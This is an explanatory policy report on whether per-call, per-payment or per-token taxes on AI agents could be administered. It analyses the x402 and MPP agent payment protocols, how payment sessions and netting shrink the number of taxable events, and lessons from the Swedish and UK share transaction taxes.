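# Can Per-Transaction Taxes on AI Agents Be Administered?

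## What would be taxed, and what makes a tax administrable

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as calling services or making payments, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and order supplies. Agents constantly use other software to do this work, and some of it charges a fee for each use, often a fraction of a cent.

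Some politicians, researchers and AI executives want to tax AI use by the unit. This would be a transaction-level tax, which is charged on each event rather than on a firm's yearly profit or income. Governments already tax some high-volume events, such as share trades, this way. For AI agents, the first difficulty is defining the tax base, the thing or event the law taxes, because an agent produces several kinds of event in very different numbers.

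### Calls, payments and tokens

A call is one request from one program to another, whether or not money changes hands. A payment is a transfer of money for something the agent buys. A token is a small piece of text or other data that a language model reads or writes. AI companies usually bill by the token and charge more for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) define a token tax in *Position* as a surcharge on token usage at the point of sale.

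Suppose a small firm tells an agent to find and buy an office printer for about $300. Researchers have tested agents on similar tasks. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents had to search four online shops, compare the offers and check out. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), shopping agents had up to 100 steps to choose one product. Suppose the printer agent also takes 100 steps. At each step it calls the model once to decide what to do, then calls one tool, such as a shop's search function or a product page, for a total of 200 calls. It also makes three payments: 2 cents for a price history, 5 cents for some test results and about $300 for the printer.

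The token count grows much faster. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the whole record of the task at every step. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the next and 100,000 at the last. The sum is 5.05 million, of which only 100,000 are new. With 500 tokens of output a step, the total comes to 5.1 million. These numbers are invented but plausible. The agent tasks measured in *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) took from 52,000 to 8.4 million tokens and up to 103 calls to the model. Input made up 99.1% of the tokens, and most of it was cached, meaning the provider had stored it from an earlier call.

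All this reading costs little. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) gives list prices for one small model, gpt-5.6-luna, of 20 cents per million new input tokens, 2 cents per million cached ones and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices the model's bill for the whole errand is about 18 cents. The tax bill, on the other hand, depends almost entirely on what the law counts:

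| Tax base | Units in the printer task | Tax at one cent per unit | Tax at 1% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | $2.00 | Nothing on any call without a price |
| Payments | 3 | 3 cents | $3.00 |
| Tokens | 5.1 million | $51,000 | About 0.2 cents |

Nobody would set a token tax as high as one cent per token, but even a hundredth of a cent would add $510 to the cost of a $300 printer.

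Token counts also vary for reasons that have little to do with the work. Coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) used about twice as many tokens in their most expensive runs as in their cheapest on the same problem. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools in commercial products, models that requested at least four tools at a time averaged 0.44 million tokens per task, while two models that requested about two at a time averaged 1.18 million. A buyer also could not know the tax beforehand, because the true cost of a call is known only when the model has finished its reply, as *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) points out.

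Many calls involve no sale. When a retailer's agent checks the retailer's own stock database, or hands part of a job to another agent on the same company's servers, nobody sends an invoice. A company that runs a freely available model on its own machines doesn't buy tokens either. These calls have no price on which to charge a percentage tax, and the only count of them is in the taxpayer's own logs.

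### Rates, collection and who bears the cost

A per-unit tax is a fixed sum for each unit, such as one cent per call, while a percentage tax is a share of the price paid. The choice matters more for AI than for most goods because AI prices vary so widely. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens for a top model and 20 cents for a small one, both within the commercial range of September 2026. A tax of $1 per million tokens would raise the first price by 20% and the second by 500%, and these percentages would rise as prices fell. A percentage tax avoids this problem, but it needs a real price, and a call made inside a firm or covered by a flat monthly subscription has no separate price.

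Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable for the tax, from the remitter, who sends the payment to the government. With a sales tax, the shopper owes the tax and the shop remits it. The remitter, or collection point, for the printer errand could be the model's provider, the company that processes the payments, each seller, or the firm that set the agent to work. If several of them remit tax on the same chain of sales and businesses get no exemption, the tax cascades, which means later buyers pay tax on earlier tax. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would confine token taxes to final consumers.

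Whoever remits a tax may recover it through higher prices. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the tax's incidence, and in a competitive market it depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. Levy (2010), in *A Note on the Tax Incidence Problem*, derives the split from two facts. The rise in the buyers' price and the fall in what sellers keep must add up to the tax. And buyers and sellers must cut their quantities by the same amount, since each sale has one of each. Together these give, for a small tax:

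buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity, in absolute value)

If a service costs 20 cents a call before a one-cent tax, and the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity 3, buyers bear 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, of the tax. They pay 20.75 cents and sellers keep 19.75. Supply still equals demand at these prices, because the 3.75% rise in what buyers pay cuts purchases by 3.75%, and the 1.25% fall in what sellers keep cuts supply by three times as much, which is also 3.75%.

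The supply figure here is an assumption. The demand figure is close to a preliminary estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which puts the short-run elasticity of demand for language models just above one. The evidence is not settled. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models, describes overall demand as inelastic. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, buyers would bear 91% of the tax.

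The formula for who bears a tax does not include who legally owes it. Stantcheva (2022), in *Tax Incidence and Efficiency Costs of Taxation*, gives the example of a 50-cent tax on a gallon of fuel, of which drivers bear 30 cents and producers 20, whichever side owes the tax. Lawmakers can therefore choose a collection point for its good records and address fairness elsewhere in the design, at least where both sides are equally likely to pay what they owe. Real prices do not always follow the model. Stantcheva also describes Finnish hairdressers, who passed on only about half of a cut in value-added tax but nearly all of a later increase. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, stress that the burden of an AI tax ends up on people, who might be customers, workers or shareholders of the company that pays it.

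### Why people want these taxes, and whether any exist

The main worry is that AI will shrink the wages that governments rely on for revenue. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, through payroll taxes and the income tax on wages. Profits are currently a poor substitute. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

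Other supporters want a tax to change what companies do. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists discouraging layoffs as one possible use of a tax. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) discusses taxing AI companies for harms that now fall on others, such as job losses and environmental damage. Faivre and Cen would also use the revenue to pay for government oversight of AI.

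These aims conflict. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that a tax heavy enough to cut AI use sharply also shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. The aim also determines how much activity a government can let go untaxed. A government that only wants revenue can leave calls inside firms untaxed if enough paid calls remain. But a tax meant to slow the replacement of workers has to cover internal calls, because a company that replaces its clerks with its own agents may generate mostly internal calls.

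As of early December 2026, no government appears to levy a tax aimed specifically at agents' calls or payments. Ramzanali's list, published in October, includes a token tax but nothing charged per call or per agent payment. A bill in the US Congress to tax AI tokens dates from August 6, and *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists it as under deliberation. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Virginia lawmakers have already approved a tax on a different base, the electricity that data centers use, which utilities already meter. Faivre and Cen believe it is the first US tax tied directly to that electricity use.

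### Five tests

A tax is administrable if a government can assess, collect and audit it at a cost that is small relative to the revenue, without most of the tax base escaping. Whether the tax is wise is a separate question. Chips are physical objects and fairly easy to count, but Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing hardware, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Even a tax on a real harm may also be impossible to collect. Five questions concern only administration.

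1. Can the law define the unit, and can anyone count it? "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, told Bloomberg Government. If the printer agent's request to a shop fails and the agent tries again, the law has to settle whether that is one call or two. Tokens look easier because AI companies already count them for billing, but Wamhoff and colleagues note that each company defines its own.

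2. Is there a party able to collect? It must see the event, know the amount due and be within reach of the tax authority. A shop that sells a printer meets all of these conditions. For a call between two programs on one company's server, the only candidate is the company itself.

3. Can the event be assigned to a country? The firm that wants the printer may be in Ohio, its agent on a server in Ireland and the seller of the price history in Singapore. Any of these places could claim the call. Faivre and Cen warn that even a tax on data centers' electricity or water could push companies to move computation abroad, and a small data service is far easier to move than a data center.

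4. Does the tax survive a change in how the activity is packaged? A data seller can replace thousands of one-cent lookups with a monthly subscription, which is called bundling. Programmers can merge ten requests into one call. Two companies that buy from each other all day can keep a running account and pay only the difference, which is called netting. In each case the agents do the same work and the number of taxable events collapses.

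5. Is collection cheap beside the revenue? At a hundredth of a cent per call, the printer errand yields 2 cents of tax from 200 records. No auditor could afford to look at them one by one. The sums work only if a large company can total millions of calls from a billing system that it runs anyway, and the tax authority can check the total from a sample.

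## A levy on payments between AI agents

Payments are the easiest events in the printer errand for an outsider to count. Agents often pay for small services over public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. Suppose a government charged a levy of one cent on each payment.

### How an agent pays

The most widely used standard for such payments is x402, which Coinbase, a US crypto company, introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from one of the status codes that web servers send with their replies. Code 404 means that a page is missing, and 402 means "Payment Required", though websites hardly used it for decades. When the printer agent buys its 2-cent price history, the purchase follows these steps, which Coinbase sets out in its documentation:

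1. The agent requests the price history from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The agent signs an authorization to move 2 cents from its wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached. The money is a stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to an ordinary one, in this case the dollar.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks that the payment is valid.
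5. The server prepares the price history.
6. The facilitator posts the transfer to the blockchain, and the server delivers the price history with a receipt.

The buyer needs no account with the seller.

Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, a blockchain built for stablecoins, wrote a second standard, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). A purchase starts with the same 402 reply. The main difference, according to MPP's *Frequently asked questions*, is that x402 works only on blockchains, while MPP also accepts cards and other methods. A single request typically costs between 1 and 10 cents. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists a minimum of 50 cents for a card payment and one cent for a stablecoin payment, so an agent could use a card to buy the printer but not the price history.

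### How many payments there are

x402's own website gives 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million over the "last 30 days", or 32 cents each. The counter seems to have stopped, though. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* dates the $24 million to the period from February 5 to March 7, 2026, and Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, still presented the same totals as current on July 30.

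The dollar figure is also doubtful. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three measures of the same 30 days. The website's figure is $24 million, but blockchain records from the data company Allium show about $3 million. An analyst at another firm, Artemis, then removed wash trades, in which money circulates between wallets without a real sale, leaving $1.6 million.

Activity appears much lower in later totals than on the website. Merit Systems' *x402* gives a running total of 200.2 million payments worth $52.9 million by August 8, 2026, and KPMG's *The next era of payments* gives 161.32 million payments worth $43.57 million for February. If both figures come from the same running total, x402 handled roughly 7 million payments a month between those dates, about a tenth of the website's figure. Merit Systems' *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* gives a smaller total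 for MPP of 2.3 million transactions worth $314,400.

Much of what remains comes from a small number of wallets. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes one wallet on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, that had bought from the same address about three times a second for 52 days, paying about 0.7 cents each time. On Polygon, another blockchain, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. These two groups of payments made up 83% of the agent payments that Bitquery found, leaving about 2.2 million a month. Solana, which Bitquery had to measure differently, may add many more. It carried over 800,000 payments of a cent or less on one day in August, but that count includes spam.

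Most of the $2.6 billion in Bitquery's title went through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. These transfers are unrelated to agents, but they look the same in the data as x402 payments.

### One cent or 1%

A one-cent levy would exceed the median payment on Base, which was 0.6 cents in August. The average payment is higher, at 32 cents, because a few large payments pull it up. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis in which more than 87% of payments were under 10 cents.

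| Price of the service | One-cent levy as a share of the price | 1% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 cents (average on x402's website) | 3% | 0.32 cents |
| 2 cents (the price history) | 50% | 0.02 cents |
| 0.6 cents (median on Base) | 167% | 0.006 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 1,000% | 0.001 cents |

The revenue depends heavily on which count of agent payments the government uses. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) gives the lowest estimate, putting payments by likely AI agents over x402 at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The sums below assume that nobody changes their behavior.

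| Measure of x402 payments | Payments a month | Value a month | Revenue at one cent each | Revenue at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402's website | 75.4 million | $24.2 million | $754,000 | $242,000 |
| Growth in the running total, February to August 2026 | about 7 million | about $1.7 million | about $70,000 | about $17,000 |
| Bitquery, August 2026, without Solana or the two loops | 2.2 million | not given | $22,000 | not given |
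| Hodge, likely AI agents only, 2026 | not given | $5,000 to $11,000 | not given | $50 to $110 |

The largest of these figures is only $9 million a year. US payroll taxes, at $1.8 trillion a year, bring in that much in less than three minutes. The market may grow quickly, and Chainalysis's head of research told Grigera Naón that he expects exponential growth. But growth doesn't help if people avoid making taxable payments, and a one-cent levy gives them a strong reason to do so. The busy wallet on Base would owe about $132,000 on 13.2 million purchases that cost it about $92,000. On Polygon, the levy on each payment in the loop would equal the payment itself. The owners would have to stop or pay less often.

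### A thousand payments become one

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 database lookups at a tenth of a cent each. The lookups cost $1 in total, but if the agent pays for each one separately, a levy of one cent per payment adds $10.

Under MPP, the agent can instead open a session, as Tempo's *MPP Sessions* describes. The agent first locks a deposit, say $2, in escrow on the blockchain. With each lookup it sends the seller a voucher, a signed promise to pay the running total so far. The first voucher is for a tenth of a cent, the second for two tenths and the thousandth for $1. Each voucher replaces the one before, so the seller needs to present only the last. The seller collects $1 and the agent gets the other dollar back. Tempo compares this to a gas pump, which places a hold on the driver's card and charges the final amount once.

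The blockchain records two transactions, the deposit and the settlement, whether the agent has sent 10 vouchers or 10,000. The levy falls from $10 to one cent if the law taxes only the settlement, or to two cents if it also taxes the deposit.

Engineers built sessions to save network fees, not to avoid tax. MPP's *Tempo* puts those fees at a tenth of a cent per request for separate payments and a tenth of a cent in total for a session. Bitquery found that fees on Base take about a fifth of a typical payment. A one-cent levy would be ten times the per-request fee that led engineers to build sessions.

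Other companies have built similar features. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes a batch option, in which vouchers accumulate and the money moves later. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, proposed a deferred payment scheme in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. MPP also offers subscriptions, with one payment per billing period.

The seller decides when to collect payment. In an example in MPP's *Sessions*, the server collects whenever the buyer owes $10, has used 10,000 units or a minute has passed since the last settlement. A seller facing a levy could wait a month. This carries some risk, because a buyer can request on the blockchain that the session be closed. If the seller doesn't respond within 15 minutes, the buyer can take back the whole deposit. But the seller's software can check for such requests every minute, so waiting adds little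 risk.

Taxing each voucher instead would make the authority depend on the seller's records, because the vouchers never reach the blockchain. The number of vouchers is also easy to change. MPP allows a voucher for more than the buyer has used so far, so the agent could sign a single $1 voucher at the start and let the seller count the lookups. The government would then have to tax the lookups themselves, which means taxing calls.

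Users would respond to a tax on calls by putting more into each one, but calls are harder to merge than payments. An agent often has to read one result before it can choose its next step, whereas two companies can merge a month of payments without changing the work. A tax on calls would therefore probably keep more of its base than a tax on payments, but it would lead people to write software in awkward ways. Calls also lack the public record that makes payments attractive to tax.

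### What a percentage levy misses

A 1% levy removes the tax incentive to use sessions. The database customer owes one cent in total on $1 of lookups, whether it makes one payment or a thousand. Deferring payment only delays the tax, and the government can tax the price of a monthly subscription like any other price.

Netting is more of a problem. Say two data companies' agents buy from each other all month, and the first company ends up owing $100 and the second $97. If each pays in full, a 1% levy raises $1.97. If the first pays only the $3 difference, the levy raises 3 cents. Circle, which issues USDC, the main stablecoin on x402, already offers a service that collects signed payments and settles the net positions in bulk. The law could tax the amounts before netting, and Circle would have the records because the signed payments pass through its system. But when two companies keep a running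 account between themselves, no third party has such a record.

Two companies could also avoid prices entirely. If one gives the other access to its weather data in return for traffic data, no money moves. Tax law often treats barter as a sale at market value, but a tax authority would have to learn of the swap and then work out what each side's data was worth.

Work done inside one firm also escapes the levy, which gives firms a reason to bring more work in-house. Tempo describes a coordinator agent that hires other agents to search, summarize and check facts. Suppose a model provider charges a summarizing service 80 cents, the service charges the coordinator 90 cents, and the coordinator charges its client $1. A 1% levy at each stage totals 2.7 cents. If one company does everything, the levy is one cent. That difference is too small to reorganize a business over, but with a flat levy of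 one cent per payment, it would be much larger relative to very small payments.

The simplest way to avoid the levy may be for a person to pay. Levine notes that the companies selling web scraping and image generation to agents over x402 also accept cards. A developer can buy a monthly plan by card and let an agent use it. If the levy covers only payments that agents make, neither version of it applies to that purchase.

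### Who could collect the levy

The facilitator is a plausible collection point for a tax on x402 payments because it sees the price and posts the payment, though it would have to bill the seller afterwards rather than deduct the tax from the payment. Facilitators never hold the money, and sellers can do without them, as Cloudflare explains in its documentation. On Base, 20 wallets relayed nine in ten payments in August, and Bitquery traced the funding of all 20 to a single wallet, so one operator apparently handles nearly the whole market there. Bitquery could not identify the operator, and a tax authority would have to do so before it could send a bill.

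A service that does hold the money can deduct a tax automatically. On Base, one processor already takes a 1% fee from most merchant payments it handles, and slightly more from the rest. A contract on the blockchain holds the buyer's money in escrow, and the fee terms are part of the payment. The processor earned $59,295 in August from fewer than 75 merchants. A percentage levy is therefore technically easy, but these merchants chose their processor, and two others in the same system charged nothing. A tax that applied to only some processors would drive merchants to the rest.

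Card networks and large payment companies are easier to find and regulate. Stripe knows the businesses it serves and pays the money into their Stripe balances, so it could withhold a levy. But the card networks would handle very little of this trade because of the 50-cent minimum. Stripe also handles stablecoin payments, but sellers can accept those without it.

A levy collected by Circle could cover nearly all x402 payments, since Hodge found that 99.6% of the value settled over x402 was in USDC. But Circle would have difficulty telling purchases from other transfers, because shops, trading venues and the contract that carried most of Bitquery's $2.6 billion use the same type of signed authorization as x402. Circle could instead charge every USDC transfer, but that would be a tax on moving money in general, like the levies that some African countries have put on mobile money. Agents could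 also switch to another stablecoin.

That leaves the sellers, who know the price of each purchase and keep the vouchers. Of about 80,600 addresses that sold something on Base in July, about 79,300 made fewer than ten sales, and less than 5% of those sold anything in August. The median seller in August took in $2.50, on which a 1% levy is 2.5 cents. A government could exempt the small sellers and collect the levy from the roughly 1,300 that made ten or more sales, which is a manageable number. But these are addresses, not registered companies, and a seller can open new ones to stay below the limit. The government would be in a weaker position than a platform that collects sales tax for the shops it hosts, because the platform knows which shops it has.

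Self-held wallets make all of this harder because their owners keep the keys and can send money without a bank or an exchange. The authority can see on the blockchain that one address paid another 2 cents, but not who owns either address or which country the owners live in. It therefore might not know whom to bill, even if it could count the taxable payments exactly.

Existing crypto reporting rules would give tax authorities only some of the information they need. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), an international standard, exchanges and similar companies report their customers' transactions to tax authorities. The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate that the events CARF covers made up 14% of taxable activity on six blockchains in 2025. The other 86% included payments and direct transfers between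 users. CARF reports might still help an authority trace the owner of a wallet, for example when a developer buys USDC on an exchange and sends it to an agent, but they would not list what the agent bought.

### Telling an agent from a person

A levy on agents' payments also needs a way to recognize an agent, which the blockchain doesn't provide. An ordinary script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record as an AI agent, and Cloudflare notes that the buyer can also be an app that a person is using.

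Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share. He first removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left about half the money, $25.6 million. Under a loose test, he counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to be in a public registry of agents or to buy from more than one seller. The loose test classed 7.5% of the money as agents' spending, and the strict one 0.6%.

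A tax assessment needs an answer for each payer, so a twelvefold range won't do, though it might be acceptable in market research. Hodge also admits that an agent with a single job, which pays one service the same price every time, would look like a script. If a tax depended on the test, owners of other agents would have a reason to make theirs look like scripts too.

Some payments carry labels. Allium can identify MPP charges on Tempo's blockchain because each contains a short code for the protocol and the seller. MPP's *Stripe* describes a "machine_payment" tag that the software adds to Stripe's records by default. But sellers can overwrite that tag, and Stripe gets no record of session settlements below one cent. Even an accurate label shows only that the payment went through MPP, which scripts can use as well as AI agents.

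Card credentials are more promising. Stripe can issue a token that lets an agent use a customer's card within set limits, so the payment company knows that the purchase came through an agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both from 2025, an approved agent similarly presents a credential that identifies it. These systems can show that a payment came from an agent, but the lack of a credential doesn't show that it came from a person, because an agent with a browser and its owner's card number can fill in an ordinary checkout page. Today its owner may prefer the credential because shops may block software they don't recognize. If using the credential added a tax to every purchase, some owners would go back to the card number.

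## Taxes on share trades

Share traders, like the owners of agents, can often choose between several ways of doing the same deal. Sweden and the UK both taxed share trades in the 1980s. Sweden taxed investors for using a Swedish broker and abolished the tax after eight years, while the UK taxed anyone who bought shares in a UK company and still does.

### Sweden taxed the broker

From January 1984, Sweden taxed share trades made through Swedish brokers, charging the buyer and the seller 0.5% of the price each. In July 1986 it doubled the rate, bringing the total tax on a trade to 2%. The tax fell on brokers' services partly because its supporters in the labor movement objected to the high pay of young people in finance (Campbell and Froot, 1994, *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*).

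Foreign investors could easily avoid the tax by using a broker in London. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that a large part of the trading moved there after the 1986 increase. Stockholm handled 27% of the trading in Ericsson, Sweden's most actively traded company, in 1988, 23% in 1989, and 41% in 1992, after the tax had ended. Stockholm's average share for large Swedish companies changed much less, from 61% in 1988 to 52% in 1991 and 56% in 1992, so the tax was probably not the only reason to trade in London.

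Tax payments give clearer evidence of avoidance. Campbell and Froot studied a group of large US institutions that owed 2% for buying and later selling Swedish shares through Swedish brokers. The institutions paid 1.36% on average in 1987 but 0.26% by 1990, although the official rate had not changed. Swedish investors had fewer ways to avoid the tax, since moving money abroad to trade there triggered another tax three times as large. They seem to have traded less instead.

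In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds, Treasury bills (short-term government debt) and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the prices of these securities). The rates were very low, but traders responded more strongly than they had to the tax on shares.

| What investors traded | Highest tax on a deal worth 1 million kronor | Trading in the first week, compared with summer 1987 |
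|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 300 kronor | Down about 85% |
| Futures on bonds and bills | 300 kronor | Down about 98% |
| Treasury bills | 100 kronor | Down about 20% |

Investors could avoid the tax without going abroad. A future is a standard contract, traded through an exchange, that fixes the price of a later deal. Banks could write forward-rate agreements, which had almost the same payoff and which the tax did not cover. By mid-1989, the banks had standardized these agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures they replaced.

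Sweden's Finance Ministry had expected 1.5 billion kronor a year from the tax on bonds, bills and their derivatives. It received about 50 million, or 3% of the forecast. Barr and Sellin report in *Throwing sand in the gears* that one of the country's two options exchanges had to close, partly because trading fell. The government also worried that the tax was raising its own borrowing costs. It ended this tax in April 1990 and the tax on shares in December 1991.

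Some supporters hoped the tax would calm the markets as well as raise money. Barr and Sellin, who worked at Sweden's central bank, tested this with up to 25 years of share prices and 10 years of Treasury bill prices. In their statistical model, volatility depends on its own recent level and on the tax rate. They found that the tax had no significant effect on volatility in either direction. A government that taxed agents to slow them down could also be disappointed if the activity continued somewhere it couldn't observe.

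### The UK taxes the change of ownership

The UK has two taxes on share purchases, both normally at 0.5%. Stamp duty applies to transfers on paper, and stamp duty reserve tax covers nearly all electronic trades. HMRC's *Stamp Taxes on Shares Manual*, the tax authority's guide for its staff, explains that the reserve tax applies regardless of where the parties live or make the deal. The rule comes from the *Finance Act 1996*.

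If a fund in New York buys £10,000 of shares in a UK company from a fund in Singapore, the buyer owes £50, even if no UK broker takes part. The New York fund can't avoid the tax by changing brokers, because it becomes the shares' legal owner only through an entry in the company's register. Campbell and Froot point out that investors could find a near-perfect substitute for a Swedish broker but not for a share in Volvo. The US institutions that had largely escaped Sweden's tax paid close to the full 0.5% in the UK. In the 1992–93 fiscal year, the UK tax raised £830 million, equal to about 0.4% of the value of UK shares traded on the London Stock Exchange in 1992.

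A settlement system called CREST collects most of the tax. After a trade, the buyer's and the seller's firms each enter the details, along with a code for the tax rate or an exemption. CREST checks that the two entries match, that the seller has the shares and that the buyer can pay. It then moves the shares and the money, and takes the tax from the buyer's account. Its direct links to company registrars allow the share register to change at the same moment. HMRC receives the tax and a daily record of every transaction. The company that runs CREST is legally responsible for collecting and paying the tax, so HMRC can deal with one operator instead of thousands of investors.

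To save on fees, some firms that use CREST began netting their clients' trades, which means they offset purchases against sales and sent CREST only the difference. The individual trades then went untaxed, although the law required tax on each one. According to HMRC, since 2014 these firms have been able to mark the net transfer with a special code so that CREST doesn't tax it, and submit the underlying trades separately for assessment. The same method could in principle work for the payment sessions that agents use, but firms that use CREST are known members of a single system, while anyone with a wallet can open a session.

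### An unstamped transfer

Paper transfers never pass through CREST, and HMRC has no direct power to enforce stamp duty on them, so it relies on the buyer's need for a valid document. Under an 1891 law, nobody can use an unstamped transfer as evidence in a civil court, and a company's registrar may not act on one. A registrar who does faces a penalty, according to *Taxation* (2008), a British tax magazine. A buyer who pays for the shares but not the tax can't become their registered owner, which makes it difficult to vote, collect dividends or sell.

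The threat is weaker against buyers who don't need to prove ownership yet. They can put off paying, because a document becomes valid once the owner pays the duty with any penalty and interest. This isn't a serious problem for shares, since most buyers want to appear in the register promptly.

The government plans to replace both taxes with a single Securities Transfer Tax by late 2027, according to Investment Week's *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax* (2026). The main rate will stay at 0.5%, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *The New UK Securities Transfer Tax* (2026). The draft law, *Finance Bill (Future Measures)*, keeps a check at registration for paper transfers. Before registering a new owner, a company must receive either HMRC's acknowledgment of a tax return or the applicant's statement that no return was necessary. A company officer who breaks this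 rule faces a £300 penalty.

The company would therefore check that the buyer had filed a return, and HMRC would have to check that the amount was right. Another lawyer, Kennedy (2026), in *Securities transfer tax*, describes the change as a move from a "voluntary" tax on documents to a mandatory one with filing duties and penalties. The government apparently wants ordinary enforcement powers even when it has a register to rely on.

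### What still escapes

The largest gaps in the UK tax involve deals that never reach the register. An investor who expects a company's shares to rise could buy £10,000 worth and pay £50 in tax. A contract for difference with a bank can give the investor the same gain or loss without a purchase. If the shares rise by 5%, the bank pays the investor £500, and if they fall by 5%, the investor pays the bank £500. No shares change hands between them, so the investor owes no tax. Futures on UK shares work similarly and are also untaxed.

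The bank may want to protect itself by buying the actual shares, and that purchase would normally be taxable. But if the bank qualifies as an intermediary, a firm whose business is dealing in shares, it pays nothing either. The exemption makes sense because a dealer may buy shares from one investor and sell them to another within minutes, and without it the same shares would be taxed twice on their way between the two. The draft law limits the exemption to dealers that an exchange or HMRC has recognized, and excludes fund managers, insurers and pension schemes. It also lets the Treasury replace the exemption with a reduced rate of up to 0.1%.

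A tax on agents' purchases would need a similar exemption for agents that buy to resell. HMRC can keep a list of share dealers because they are regulated firms. A list of these agents would be far longer and would change every day.

Depositary receipts are another gap. A bank holds shares in a UK company and issues receipts that investors trade among themselves, often in New York. The bank remains the registered owner, so these trades don't appear in the register. The UK charges 1.5% when shares enter this arrangement, three times the rate on an ordinary purchase, and nothing on later trades. An investor who expects the receipts to change hands many times still saves money. In the second half of 1992, receipts made up 16% of all trading in UK shares and receipts.

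People can also trade less. Studies that Campbell and Froot review suggest that a 10% rise in trading costs reduces trading by 10% to 17% in the long run. The UK tax made up about half of the cost of trading, so these estimates imply that it cut trading by more than half. Campbell and Froot recommend the estimates only for rough calculations, because the studies do not adequately account for investors' untaxed alternatives.

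### France, Italy and the European Union

France introduced its own tax on share purchases in August 2012, and Italy followed in March 2013. Both taxes apply based on where the company that issued the shares is based, and both exempt shares in smaller companies. France started at 0.2% and has charged 0.4% since April 2025. Italy doubled its rates in January 2026, to 0.2% for purchases on an exchange and 0.4% for most others.

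Coelho, an economist who studied how investors responded to the two taxes, found that they no longer typically moved trades abroad, because they had so many other ways to avoid the tax. High-frequency traders on the exchanges, whose orders both countries also charge under separate rules, responded most strongly by far. Coelho used the short-run fall in share prices to measure how far investors moved out of the taxed shares altogether. This shift was much smaller than simple models predict. The finding fits the UK's experience, where a tax that follows the company keeps a good part of its base even though the fastest traders avoid it.

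In 2011 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide tax that would have covered bonds and derivatives as well as shares. This would have closed some of the gaps in the UK's design, but it would also have taxed the markets where governments borrow. The Swedish National Debt Office rejected the plan in *European Commission proposal for a directive on a common system of taxation*, warning that the basis for trading in government bonds would largely disappear. EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and several refused. Eleven countries then tried to go ahead on their own from 2013, but they never agreed on a common tax.

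### Do agents have anything like a share register?

A share is a claim on a company, and the buyer needs the company to recognize it for years. By contrast, when the printer agent buys a price history for 2 cents, it receives the data within seconds and uses it at once. Nobody checks afterwards whether the agent was entitled to the data, so a missing tax receipt would not matter later. The same is true of calls inside a firm, where one company controls both ends.

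The small size of agent payments is also a problem. Osborne Clarke's *UK publishes draft legislation for new Securities Transfer Tax* (2026) explains that the UK will end its current exemption for share transfers up to £1,000. But the draft law rounds the tax to the nearest penny, so at 0.5%, no tax is due on a purchase of less than £1. Most agent payments are for less than 10 cents, so a tax on agents would have to add up many purchases before calculating what is due.

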